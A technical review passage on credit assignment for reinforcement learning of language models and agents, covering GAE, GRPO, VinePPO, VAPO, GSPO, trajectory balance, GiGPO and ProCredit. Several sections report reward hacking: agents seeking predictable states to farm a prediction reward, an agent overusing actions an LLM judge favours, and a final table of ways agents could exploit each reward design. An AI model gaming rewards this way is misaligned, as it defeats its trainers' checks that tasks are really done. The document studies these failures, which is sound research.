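Each δ is one of the critic's TD residuals. The advantage is a single residual when λ = 0 and the observed return minus V(s_t) when λ = 1, because the residuals then telescope. Intermediate settings of λ weight longer and shorter returns as TD(λ) does.

Schulman and colleagues point out that λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate. With λ = 1, the estimate is noisier, but even an inaccurate critic adds no bias, because V(s_t) doesn't depend on which token comes next. They considered bias more dangerous because no amount of data removes it.

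Language-model training normally sets γ = 1 and has often used λ = 0.95, a value that worked well on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout a trajectory. When a long answer gets a single reward at the end, only the final residual contains that reward, and its weight shrinks very quickly for tokens further from the end.

| Tokens before the end | Weight on the final residual |
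|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.0059 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^-23 |

For a token far from the end, the critic's later estimates take the place of the reward in the formula. The estimated advantage is a weighted average of those later estimates minus the critic's current one, with 99.4% of the weight on estimates for the next 100 tokens. An early token therefore gets credit for a right answer only if the critic's estimates rise within those 100 tokens to reflect the answer's higher chance of being right.

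If the critic is accurate, this helps by removing the randomness of the next thousand tokens. But if the critic also trains on targets with λ = 0.95, it has the same difficulty learning about the result. Its targets look ahead about 20 tokens on average, so if values were stored in a table, information from the end of a 10,000-token answer would need roughly 500 successive updates to reach the start. Shared parameters reduce that number, but the critic still learns about early tokens mostly from its own estimates.

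### Removing the critic

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which omits the critic, mainly to save memory and compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the model it helps to train.

GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive idea or a mistake that the model later corrected.

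This whole-trajectory objective doesn't bootstrap, so there are no critic errors to accumulate. It provides no learning signal when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on maths before other subjects, uses a version that keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers.

### A critic that could barely rank the next step

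GRPO's success was puzzling, since finer credit assignment should help. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether PPO's critic provided it. They took partial solutions to MATH problems from a 7-billion-parameter model and had the model finish each one 256 times. They used the share of correct answers as the true value of that partial solution.

A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the true value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. In a second test, the critic scored five possible next steps sampled from the same point. For most of training, it did little better than chance (20%) at giving the best step the highest value.

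The critics had looked fine on a standard check, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. They could probably do this and still rank steps poorly because problems differ so much in difficulty. A critic can explain most of the variance by recognising which problems are hard, but choosing between two next steps depends on much smaller differences within one problem. The critics' errors also grew later in the solutions, where the text was less like their training data.

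These critics learned from complete returns rather than from their own later estimates, so bootstrapping in their targets can't explain the failure. The more likely cause is poor generalisation to new solutions.

VinePPO replaces the learned critic with fresh samples. At each reasoning step, the model finishes the solution nine times, and the share of correct answers is the value estimate. A step's advantage is the change in this estimate from before the step to after it. This is easy with a language model, which can restart from any partial text. The method gives each step its own credit without bootstrapping.

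Nine samples give a rough estimate of a state's chance of success. When the true chance is 0.5, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24, so one comparison would rarely detect a step that raises the chance by 0.1. VinePPO's estimates were still within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. An estimate from nine samples can't be within 0.05 of 0.5, because the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9, so most of the tested states must have been nearly certain to succeed or fail.

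For VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues changed only PPO's value estimates and kept the settings they had tuned for PPO. VinePPO beat both PPO and GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, and its lead over PPO was larger on MATH. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in 2.8 times fewer updates and about two-thirds of the time, even though each update took up to twice as long. Using nine samples instead of one or three also improved accuracy, so noise in the estimates did reduce accuracy.

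### How a bad start shortens the answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported a more severe failure. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths with ordinary PPO, its answers quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the critic's starting point. Developers often initialise a critic from a reward model trained to score finished responses. Such a model gives lower scores to unfinished text, so the critic's estimates rise as a response gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good. Each rise produces a positive residual. With λ = 0.95, a steady rise of 0.01 per token gives a token far from the end a spurious advantage of about 0.2, while tokens close to the end get less. Yuan and colleagues measured this bias towards early tokens and attribute the shorter answers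 to it.

One of their remedies is to pretrain the critic on Monte Carlo returns, using responses sampled from a frozen policy, before policy training begins. With this change, response length no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME, a US maths competition, was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the critic overfitted with 150 steps.

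Their other remedy is to use different values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its targets are the actual results, while the policy's advantages still use a smaller λ to limit noise. They call PPO with both changes VC-PPO.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same ByteDance team, kept both remedies, made the policy's λ depend on response length, and added four changes that have little to do with the critic. The table gives accuracy on AIME problems. The two columns use different test sets and settings, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

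| Version | VC-PPO tests | VAPO tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without critic pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-dependent λ | – | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Method without a critic | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

DAPO is an improved version of GRPO. In the VAPO tests, critic pretraining made by far the largest difference, and removing it caused the same collapse as in ordinary PPO.

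The 29.4 in the VC-PPO column matches the AIME score Yuan and colleagues got when they set λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy, so the two results probably come from the same run. If so, that row shows that the policy needs λ below 1, but it doesn't test whether the critic needs λ = 1. The VAPO row does address the critic, because *VAPO* attributes its drop of 27 points to the reward fading before it reached early tokens.

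Setting the policy's λ to 0.95 and 0.99 gave scores of 41.3 and 41.9, while λ = 1 gave 29.4. The critic therefore worked best with a whole-response target, and the policy with a partly bootstrapped signal. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise harms the critic less because it fits an average to many targets, whereas noise in the advantages directly enters the policy's updates.

### The reward still doesn't reach the first token

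VAPO sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 × length). This gives 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token response, so the average look-ahead is always about 5% of the response's length. VAPO improved by 15 points with this rule.

Even with the rule, the reward has almost no direct effect on the start of any long response, because the final residual's weight at the first token is still only about e^-20, or 2 × 10^-9. The longer look-ahead makes the policy less dependent on the critic's estimates for neighbouring tokens, but at the start of the response the policy still depends on the critic for information about the result. The critic can provide this information because it trains on complete returns.

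Across three runs, VAPO peaked at 60% or 61% and never crashed. Its 10-point lead over DAPO isn't all due to the critic, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and it scored 54% without that addition. In the earlier comparison, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO beat GRPO 48.8% to 38.9% on AIME but was level with it on science questions and programming. *VAPO* also mentions an earlier PPO system that used Monte Carlo advantages throughout and only matched the methods without critics.

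These results show that a method with a well-trained critic can outperform GRPO and DAPO on long maths problems, though they come from one company, one base model and mostly one competition. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the critic's accuracy and the rule for adapting λ among VAPO's possible weak points.

Interest in critics has continued. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) cites JustRL-II, which uses a critic to train small models to reason over 128,000 tokens, and EVPO, which uses explained variance to adjust how it uses the critic. In the VinePPO tests, explained variance looked healthy even though the critic could barely rank next steps, so explained variance may not be a safe guide by itself.

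### One ratio per token or per response

Removing the critic leaves another source of instability. PPO and GRPO usually update the policy several times on the same batch, so by the later updates the responses come from a slightly older policy. Both methods correct for this with a ratio, each token's new probability divided by its old one. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the ratio is 1.1. PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which limits how far one batch can move the policy.

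Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba argued in 2025 that these per-token ratios make long-response training unstable. A ratio corrects for old data only on average over many samples, but training uses just one sampled token per context. They argued that the ratios therefore mostly add noise, which builds up over a long response and which clipping makes worse. Since the reward is given to the whole response, their method, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), uses a single ratio for each response.

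The exact correction for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, which can vary enormously. If each of 10,000 tokens has a log ratio of +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the product is typically about 2.7 or its inverse. If every log ratio is +0.01, the product is e^100. GSPO instead uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which is about 1.0001 in the first case and 1.01 in the second. The geometric mean varies much less, but it no longer corrects exactly for the old data.

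The GRPO formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* already had one ratio per response, though without the geometric mean, while the formula in *Reasoning Curriculum* has one per token.

Zheng and colleagues reported that GSPO steadied training most clearly in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. After an update, the same token may take a different route, so its probability can jump. In December 2025, the same team published results that made the case for sequence-level ratios less clear-cut. They showed that a per-token objective approximates the whole-response objective well when the old and new policies stay close. They also found that per-token corrections could train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model stably, given clipping and a way of keeping each token's route fixed when the data were older.

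The dispute over GSPO is about how to correct for old data without adding too much noise. GSPO's ratio compares two versions of the policy on the same text, and the method never uses an estimate at one token as the target for another, so it is not evidence against per-step consistency objectives.

### Trajectory balance for whole answers

Trajectory balance needs no such ratio, because its correct solution is the same whichever policy wrote the responses, provided they cover the possible answers. When researchers apply it to a language model, they usually define the target as the original model's distribution, with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Here r is the reward and β controls how strongly the target favours it. The residual for a response y to a prompt x is then

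log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r/β

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the original. The backward policy drops out, as it did for the bit strings.

Suppose β = 0.5, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If the original model was equally likely to write either, the target makes the right answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the wrong one. Once the model reaches that ratio, the residuals are equal and the loss no longer changes the model.

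Each prompt has its own Z, and estimating it would normally require another learned model. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) instead estimate log Z from a group of responses to the same prompt. They choose the value that makes the group's average residual zero, so the loss measures how much the other terms vary within the group. This works because, as Hu and colleagues showed, a residual shared by all trajectories doesn't affect the samples.

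In their system, several processors generate responses with slightly outdated copies of the model while another trains on a shared store of those responses, so neither side has to wait for the other. On GSM8K, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% over three runs. Training took 82 minutes on four processors, nearly 50 times faster than VinePPO, the only other method with comparable accuracy.

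The speed-up comes from the whole system, and the VinePPO time is an estimate from its published step times, so the speed-up is weak evidence of how well a model learns from a given response under each loss. In a separate test on summarising online posts, a reward model scored summaries from a 410-million-parameter model trained with trajectory balance above the reference summaries 86% of the time, the same rate as with PPO.

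Bartoldson and colleagues also describe several instabilities:

- Trajectory balance had noisy gradients, so they used 20 responses per prompt where similar methods might use four.
- Lower final values of β tended to improve accuracy on GSM8K, but training became unstable at about 0.003. When they refreshed the outdated copies every four steps instead of every two, 0.004 was already too low.
- Old data still hurt. On GSM8K, they drew 95% of training samples from the most recent batch of responses. On the summaries, lowering that share from 50% to 40% cut the win rate from 82% to 67%.

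They suggest reducing the noise by learning from partial responses, which would bring back some of the local estimates that trajectory balance removed.

### Responses from 50 updates ago

Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, tested a much longer delay. They trained language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems, using responses from versions of the model that were 50 updates old. They report that standard GRPO can't be used with this delay. A PPO loss with several modern stability measures gave inconsistent results across model families. Their own losses worked without clipping or probability ratios.

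The delay disadvantages methods that rely on nearly current data, so the results can't show which loss is better when the data are current. They do support the idea that training with a whole-response consistency loss can remain stable on data that would destabilise ordinary policy gradients.

On current data, the average gradient of the squared residual is that of the *reverse KL divergence*, which heavily penalises answers that are unlikely under the target but does little to stop the model from neglecting some kinds of good answer. Fawkes and Hartford therefore derived a family of losses that have the same correct solution but penalise errors differently during training. In their language-model tests, changing the loss traded reward against variety, as the theory predicted.

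A small β can also make these losses explode. With β = 0.005, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's target weight by e^200. Clipping that factor at e^20 would avoid the overflow, but every reward above 0.1 would then get the same factor. One solution is to multiply the residual by β before computing the loss, then divide the loss by β. For the squared loss, this reduces the gradient from a residual of 200 to that of a residual of 1, much like lowering the learning rate. For losses that grow exponentially, it also prevents the overflow.

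Fawkes and Hartford show that the loss used to train Kimi K2, a large deployed open-weight model from China, is a version of trajectory balance with the same rescaling and with the group's average reward in place of the estimate of log Z.

### The normaliser is a critic for the prompt

A test with fresh data was less favourable to trajectory balance. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with FlowRL, which uses trajectory balance and learns Z with a small network. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

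| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.1 | 37.2 |
| FlowRL | 27.1 | 36.5 |
| PACED-RL | 32.1 | 40.1 |

With the smaller model, replacing FlowRL's learned Z with an estimate from the group sped up training and improved accuracy. This suggests that part of FlowRL's problem was an inaccurate Z, much as PPO's problem was an inaccurate critic.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the reference model is the policy that wrote the responses, and rewards are 0 or 1, then β log Z is approximately that policy's probability of solving the problem. A learned Z is therefore a critic that makes one prediction per prompt, before the response begins, whereas PPO's critic makes one at every token. GRPO's average reward for a group of responses also estimates this probability.

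PACED-RL also learns Z and uses it to choose problems that the model currently solves about half the time. It then replays correct answers to the problems where its estimate of Z was least accurate. In the paper that proposed it, PACED-RL beat the version of FlowRL that estimates Z from the group, so learning Z can be worthwhile when Z is used for more than normalising the loss.

PACED-RL's lead over GRPO is weak evidence for trajectory balance itself. Without the replay, PACED-RL scored 30.2 on the smaller model. MoPPS, which also picks problems of medium difficulty but predicts difficulty from past results, scored 30.4. Choosing better problems may therefore account for much of the gain. Kim and colleagues also selected each method's best checkpoint using the benchmarks they report, which can hide a later collapse in any run.

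## Rewarding agents over dozens or hundreds of turns, 2025 to 2026

A language model writes the whole trajectory when it solves a maths problem, but an agent writes only part of its trajectory. Each *turn* consists of an action, such as a shell command or a click, and the response from a program or website. Those responses can vary at random and show only part of the environment's state. A critic that reads the same transcript can't detect a crashed background job or a missing file, which makes the value of a step hard to learn. The agent also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, so one mistake may ruin an otherwise good attempt.

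Attempts also take a lot of compute. In the main experiment of *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 2,880 attempts of up to 50 turns each for every update of a 14-billion-parameter model.

In this work, "less stable" mostly means a missing or noisy training signal, reward hacking, or a sudden collapse in the success rate. Few of the methods bootstrap, so the kind of divergence seen in Q-learning rarely comes up.

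### What one final reward costs

Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the other steps, and any wrong step ruins the task. It then completes a 100-step task with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. If GRPO uses groups of eight attempts, a group in which all eight fail provides no training signal.

| Steps in the task | Success rate | Groups of eight with no success | Average steps taken per success |
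|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 0.2% | 55 |
| 100 | 13% | 32% | 750 |
| 300 | 0.23% | 98% | 129,000 |

Going from 100 steps to 300 makes each success about 170 times as expensive.

The assumption that any wrong step ruins the task is strict, since real agents notice and fix many of their mistakes. If this agent repaired half of its wrong steps, it would complete 4.9% of the 300-step tasks. That is a large improvement, but 67% of groups would still contain no success and so be useless.

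Larger groups help up to a point. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Pu and colleagues give the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure as

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

For a task with a 5% success rate, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. For the 300-step task, which has a 0.23% success rate, the chance is only 7% with 32 attempts, and reaching 50% would take about 300 attempts.

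When only one of the n attempts in a group succeeds, GRPO's scaling gives it an advantage of √(n − 1) and each failure −1/√(n − 1). With eight attempts, these are +2.6 and −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces every action in one lucky attempt, including its mistakes.

### Collapse in short games

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how multi-turn training breaks down. They trained models with half a billion parameters on three small games. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes but can't pull them back out of a corner. In Frozen Lake, it slips at random. In Bandit, it chooses once between two options with uncertain payoffs. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each attempt lasted at most five turns and ten actions.

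On Bandit and Sokoban, both PPO and GRPO improved at first and then collapsed. The models' reasoning was varied early on but shrank to a few stock phrases, repeated whatever the situation. The researchers call this the *Echo Trap*. Bandit takes only one turn, so a long horizon can't be the whole cause.

Warning signs often appeared before the collapse. In PPO training on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards fell sharply around step 40, about 50 steps before the average reward collapsed. The size of the gradient spiked later, and training rarely recovered after that.

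PPO, which has a critic, stayed stable longer than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban. But GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, probably because random slips make the value of a position hard to estimate. Both did well on WebShop, where the model was already fairly good before training.

One remedy was to train only on the starting positions where results varied most between attempts. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the most variable 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. Wang and colleagues also suspect that rewarding only success lets good reasoning fade, because lucky trial and error earns the same reward. In Sokoban, the model's average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90. They suggest finer rewards but leave testing them to later work.

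### A tiny step reward, scaled up

Adding a small reward at every step would give the silent groups a training signal. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) showed that this can destroy training even when the step rewards telescope. The main task was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with up to 50 steps per attempt. Before each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next. It earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy at each step, and 10 for completing the task. The step rewards could therefore change the total for an attempt by at most 0.1.

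On ALFWorld, every run that combined this reward with GRPO's usual scaling collapsed, whether the model had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The agents ended up in situations they could predict almost perfectly and completed almost no tasks.

The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which had already magnified small differences between step scores in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. When every attempt in a group fails, the tiny step rewards are the main differences left. If half of these rewards are +0.01 and half are −0.01, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages become +1 and −1, exactly as large as if half the attempts had succeeded. Making the rewards ten times smaller also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages don't change. Wang tried multipliers of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the success rate ended at 1% or below each time.

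Telescoping didn't prevent the collapse because the algorithm scaled the rewards of individual steps, which kept varying, and never used their sum. The guarantee behind potential-based shaping didn't apply either, since the potential depended on the agent's own predictions. Removing only the division stopped the collapse, but training then did only about as well as it did without the step reward.

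### Comparing actions taken from the same page

Step-level credit can be assigned without a new reward if several attempts pass through the same state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method based on this idea. GiGPO adds an advantage for the whole attempt, as in GRPO, to one that compares an action with other actions taken from an identical state.

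In their WebShop example, two attempts visit the same page of search results. One agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. The other clicks "next page" and eventually fails. With a discount factor of 0.95 and one turn for each of these actions, the right click has a return of 0.95, the wrong click 0.86 and "next page" 0. Relative to their average, the advantages are about +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The ranking is correct, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. Without discounting, the right and wrong clicks would get the same credit.

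The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over three training runs. GiGPO is the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and task | PPO with a critic | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

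The comparisons added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. They work well on ALFWorld because more than 65% of the states there occur more than once, partly because untrained agents keep returning to the same states. Where no state repeats, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which presents a system for training agents from live feedback, notes that the states of terminal agents are hard to group. The bug-fixing agent would have this problem, since two attempts rarely leave the same files and command history. Two visits to one web page can also differ in ways the page doesn't show, such as what the agent has already learned, and GiGPO then rewards or penalizes the action for that difference.

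Training with a critic did much worse than GRPO with the small model and slightly better with the larger one. Researchers have since tried to adapt critics to agents. Zhang describes SWEET-RL, whose critic is given information hidden from the agent, and Turn-PPO, which treats a whole turn as one action and so shortens the critic's horizon from thousands of tokens to dozens of turns.

*T1* (2026) describes a terminal agent that learns with a critic from a single attempt at each task, so there is no group of attempts to compare. It scored 27.9% on Long-Horizon Terminal Bench, level with Gemini-3.1-Pro, and 38.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, well above the same model before reinforcement learning. These results show that critic-based training can work on long terminal tasks. Because they compare complete systems, they can't establish that a critic is better than comparing groups of attempts.

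### Rerunning the tests after every turn

If automatic tests decide whether an agent has succeeded, a trainer can also run them partway through the task. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent spends dozens of turns writing code to operate simulated everyday apps. In one task, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two other alarms, and a separate test checks each change. GRPO treats an agent that makes two of the three changes the same as one that only reads the list of alarms, because both fail the task.

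ProCredit reruns the tests after every turn. Passing all of them adds 0.5 to the reward, so each newly passed test in this task adds 0.17, and breaking it again subtracts 0.17. Completing the task adds a further 1. A turn's credit depends on the final result and the progress made from that turn onwards. Looking up the alarms just before changing one therefore gets as much credit as the change itself, while anything the agent does after its last useful change gets less.

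These rewards telescope, so switching an alarm off and on again adds no net reward. A failed attempt keeps the reward for its final progress, unlike in potential-based shaping, but that reward is always below 0.5, while a success scores 1.5.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld's standard test set, averaged over three training runs. Every method except GRPO had access to the same progress signal.

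| Method | Unit that gets the credit | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole attempt | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO plus final progress | Whole attempt | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| GiGPO without discounting | Turns grouped by tests passed | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| ProCredit | Single turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

Adding final progress to an attempt's score made no consistent difference. The gain came from crediting progress to the turn in which it happened. Further dividing each turn's reward among that turn's tokens lowered performance by 8.3 points with the smallest model and 3.6 with the middle one.

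ProCredit beat the best method that used only final results by 4.1 points with the smallest model, 1.2 with the middle one and 0.2 with the largest. All three leads are smaller than the rival method's standard deviation between runs, which was 5.6 points with the smallest model, so they could easily be due to chance. The 5.2-point lead over GRPO with the smallest model is clearer, because neither method varied by much more than a point between runs. Ma and colleagues explain that larger models have fewer groups in which every attempt fails, so the tests have less missing information to supply. In 55% of the smallest model's all-fail groups, some attempts had made more progress than others.

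GRPO's scaling magnifies those differences, as it did in Wang's experiments. But here the differences come from actual changes to the apps, so an agent can't increase its reward by becoming more predictable.

Discounting mattered more than any other setting. A factor of 0.95 lowered ProCredit's score by about 3, 10 and 13 points at the three model sizes. With that factor, an action 60 turns before the end gets only 5% of the final reward. Among successful attempts at the same task, the shortest gets the most credit for its early turns, so the agent learns to take fewer turns and skips steps that the harder tasks need. GiGPO also uses 0.95 by default, and with the largest model it scored 57.0, compared with 74.4 without discounting.

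Checked milestones depend on the quality and number of the tests. *T1*'s reward also counts passed assertions, and its developers accept that an agent could in principle farm it. They removed tasks whose tests were too weak to verify the goal and watched for growth in trajectory length. Partial credit alone does not protect against reward hacking. In a coding experiment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), agents that earned credit for each passed test began hacking slightly later than agents with an all-or-nothing reward, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

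Many bugs have only one or two failing tests, and these may all start passing on the turn when the agent writes the fix. ProCredit then gives little or no separate credit to the 60 turns of searching before it.

### When the final result was enough

Pu and colleagues blame the weak results of outcome-only training on the usual practice of making too few attempts at each task and reusing old data too much. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Each update used 32 attempts at every task, and they discarded the attempts afterwards. With a limit of 50 turns, the success rate on the standard test set rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. Allowing the trained agent 100 turns raised it to 83.2%.

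Their entry ranked first on the public AppWorld leaderboard in February 2026, with a score of 86.9%. GVPO and SALT, two earlier methods that assign credit at a finer level, had scored 72.6% and 66.2%. Both used a larger but older base model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

Pu and colleagues then retrained the agent with one setting changed at a time.

| Change | Effect on success rate, in points |
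|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts at each task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 |
| No tasks from the hardest group | −6.0 |
| Equal weight for each attempt instead of each token | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for each test passed | −1.8 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the last difference could easily be due to chance. The smaller group also meant a quarter as much data, which probably explains part of the 16.4 points.

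The penalty's benefit seems to contradict *RAGEN*, where removing it improved success and delayed collapse. Pu and colleagues suggest that training does not need the penalty when it has plenty of new tasks. Their agent revisited the same 90 tasks at every update. Without the penalty, the agent's choices lost nearly all their randomness after about 70 updates, and it stopped improving.

The partial-credit result doesn't contradict ProCredit. The partial-credit reward gave each whole attempt one score based on the number of tests passed at the end, and Ma and colleagues also found no reliable gain from doing this. None of the six changes credits a test to the turn in which it first passed. Together, the two papers suggest that a trainer who can run 32 attempts per task may not need step-level credit on AppWorld, while one with a small model or few attempts may benefit from it. Nobody has yet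 compared the two approaches with the same model and the same number of turns.

The outcome-only approach also worked on real software bugs. With a limit of 80 turns, Qwen3.5-9B fixed 31.3% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before training and 47.9% after. Pu and colleagues made one concession by scoring runs that produced no testable patch −0.2 instead of 0, so that the agent could still learn to submit something from a group with no successes.

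The best reward density may depend on model size. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares dense, partly dense and success-only rewards, and a schedule that moves from dense to success-only, on a trip-planning benchmark. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, reports that, in this comparison, smaller models benefited from staged rewards, while larger ones converged faster with simple dense rewards.

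### A judge for every turn

Some work has no automatic tests of progress. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent had four separate types of task: choosing shots, ordering them, setting the cut points, and adding sound and transitions. The last, called Fine Cut, took more than 60 turns on average, and the others took 30 to 40.

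One version used GRPO with a score for the finished edit. Two others added a language model that judged every turn, using the average of three verdicts. One of these kept the judge's weight fixed, and the other decreased it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of the 50.

| Measure | Final score only | Judge, fixed weight | Judge, fading weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
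| Setting cut points | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Fine Cut | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| All four task types | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Attempts cut off before finishing | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52 | 166 | 100 |

The judge rewarded the agent for inspecting frames and checking its own work, which helped early in training. When the judge's score had a fixed weight, the agent kept inspecting until it ran out of turns. The judge's scores kept rising after update 30 while the quality of the edits fell. The agent scored 0.48 on choosing shots, no better than the score for selecting every shot.

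This happened without the summed scores that rewarded filler in maths solutions. Zhao and colleagues compared each turn only with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, so extra turns didn't accumulate reward. But the agent could still raise its score on any turn by doing more of what the judge scored highly, whether or not this helped to finish the edit.

Fading the judge out kept most of the early benefit. The gain was largest on Fine Cut, where good and bad turns were most mixed within an attempt, so a single score for the whole attempt was least informative. On the three shorter types of task, the faded version averaged 0.57, about the same as training without a judge. Zhao and colleagues chose the fading schedule after seeing when the fixed version went wrong, and other tasks may need a different one. They also evaluated each final model four times, which doesn't measure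 how much results would vary if training were repeated.

Denser feedback still did worse. In another version, a frozen copy of the model was given either the reference answer or suggestions for each turn, and the agent learned to imitate its word choices. After training, the overall score stayed at 0.28 with the answers and fell to 0.04 with the suggestions.

A trainer who knows the correct answer can measure progress toward it without relying on opinion, as Tao and colleagues did with their frozen model. A tool call's credit depends on the proportion of the remaining gap it closes. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. Tao and colleagues don't rescale these rewards within a group, so they avoid the amplification that ruined Wang's agents.

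On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web research over a fixed set of documents, their training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include any improvement that would have come from the final-answer reward alone.

### Choosing between the designs

Segment-level credit lies between scoring every turn and scoring the whole attempt. A segment is a stretch of turns that serve one purpose, such as finding the faulty line of code. Zhao and colleagues describe Crayotter, an earlier video agent that groups consecutive edits from the same stage and assigns credit to each segment according to how the finished videos rank. *HIPIF* (2026) has the agent propose its own subgoals. To limit reward hacking, it gives no bonus for reaching them and only subtracts points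 for steps that are clearly errors according to the environment's feedback. An agent can't raise its score by collecting penalties, but it might learn to avoid necessary actions that are risky.

Restarting the agent from intermediate states, as VinePPO does with partial maths solutions, would give each turn its own credit without a learned estimate. But for a 100-turn attempt, nine restarts from every turn, each lasting another 50 turns on average, would take 45,000 turns. Feng and colleagues dismissed the idea for agents because it would require too much computation. Nine restarts from each of only five chosen points would take about 2,250 turns, which may be worthwhile when the final reward is very noisy. The trainer also has to restore the environment exactly, which is easy with a container but impossible with a live website that has changed in the meantime.

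| Design | Where bias enters | Main cost | How an agent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | Errors in the final check | Many complete attempts, and no signal when all fail | Pass the check without doing the task |
| Checked milestones | Tests that miss necessary work or favour a dead end | Writing good tests and rerunning them every turn | Satisfy the easy tests and ignore the rest |
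| Segment-level returns | Badly placed boundaries, or different states treated as the same | Little computing, but it needs repeated states or clear subgoals | Choose trivial subgoals, if reaching them earns a reward |
| Restarts from intermediate states | A restored environment that differs from the original | Up to hundreds of times as many turns | Pass the final check without doing the task |
| A judge for every turn | The judge's idea of good work | Extra model calls on every turn | Do more of whatever the judge likes |

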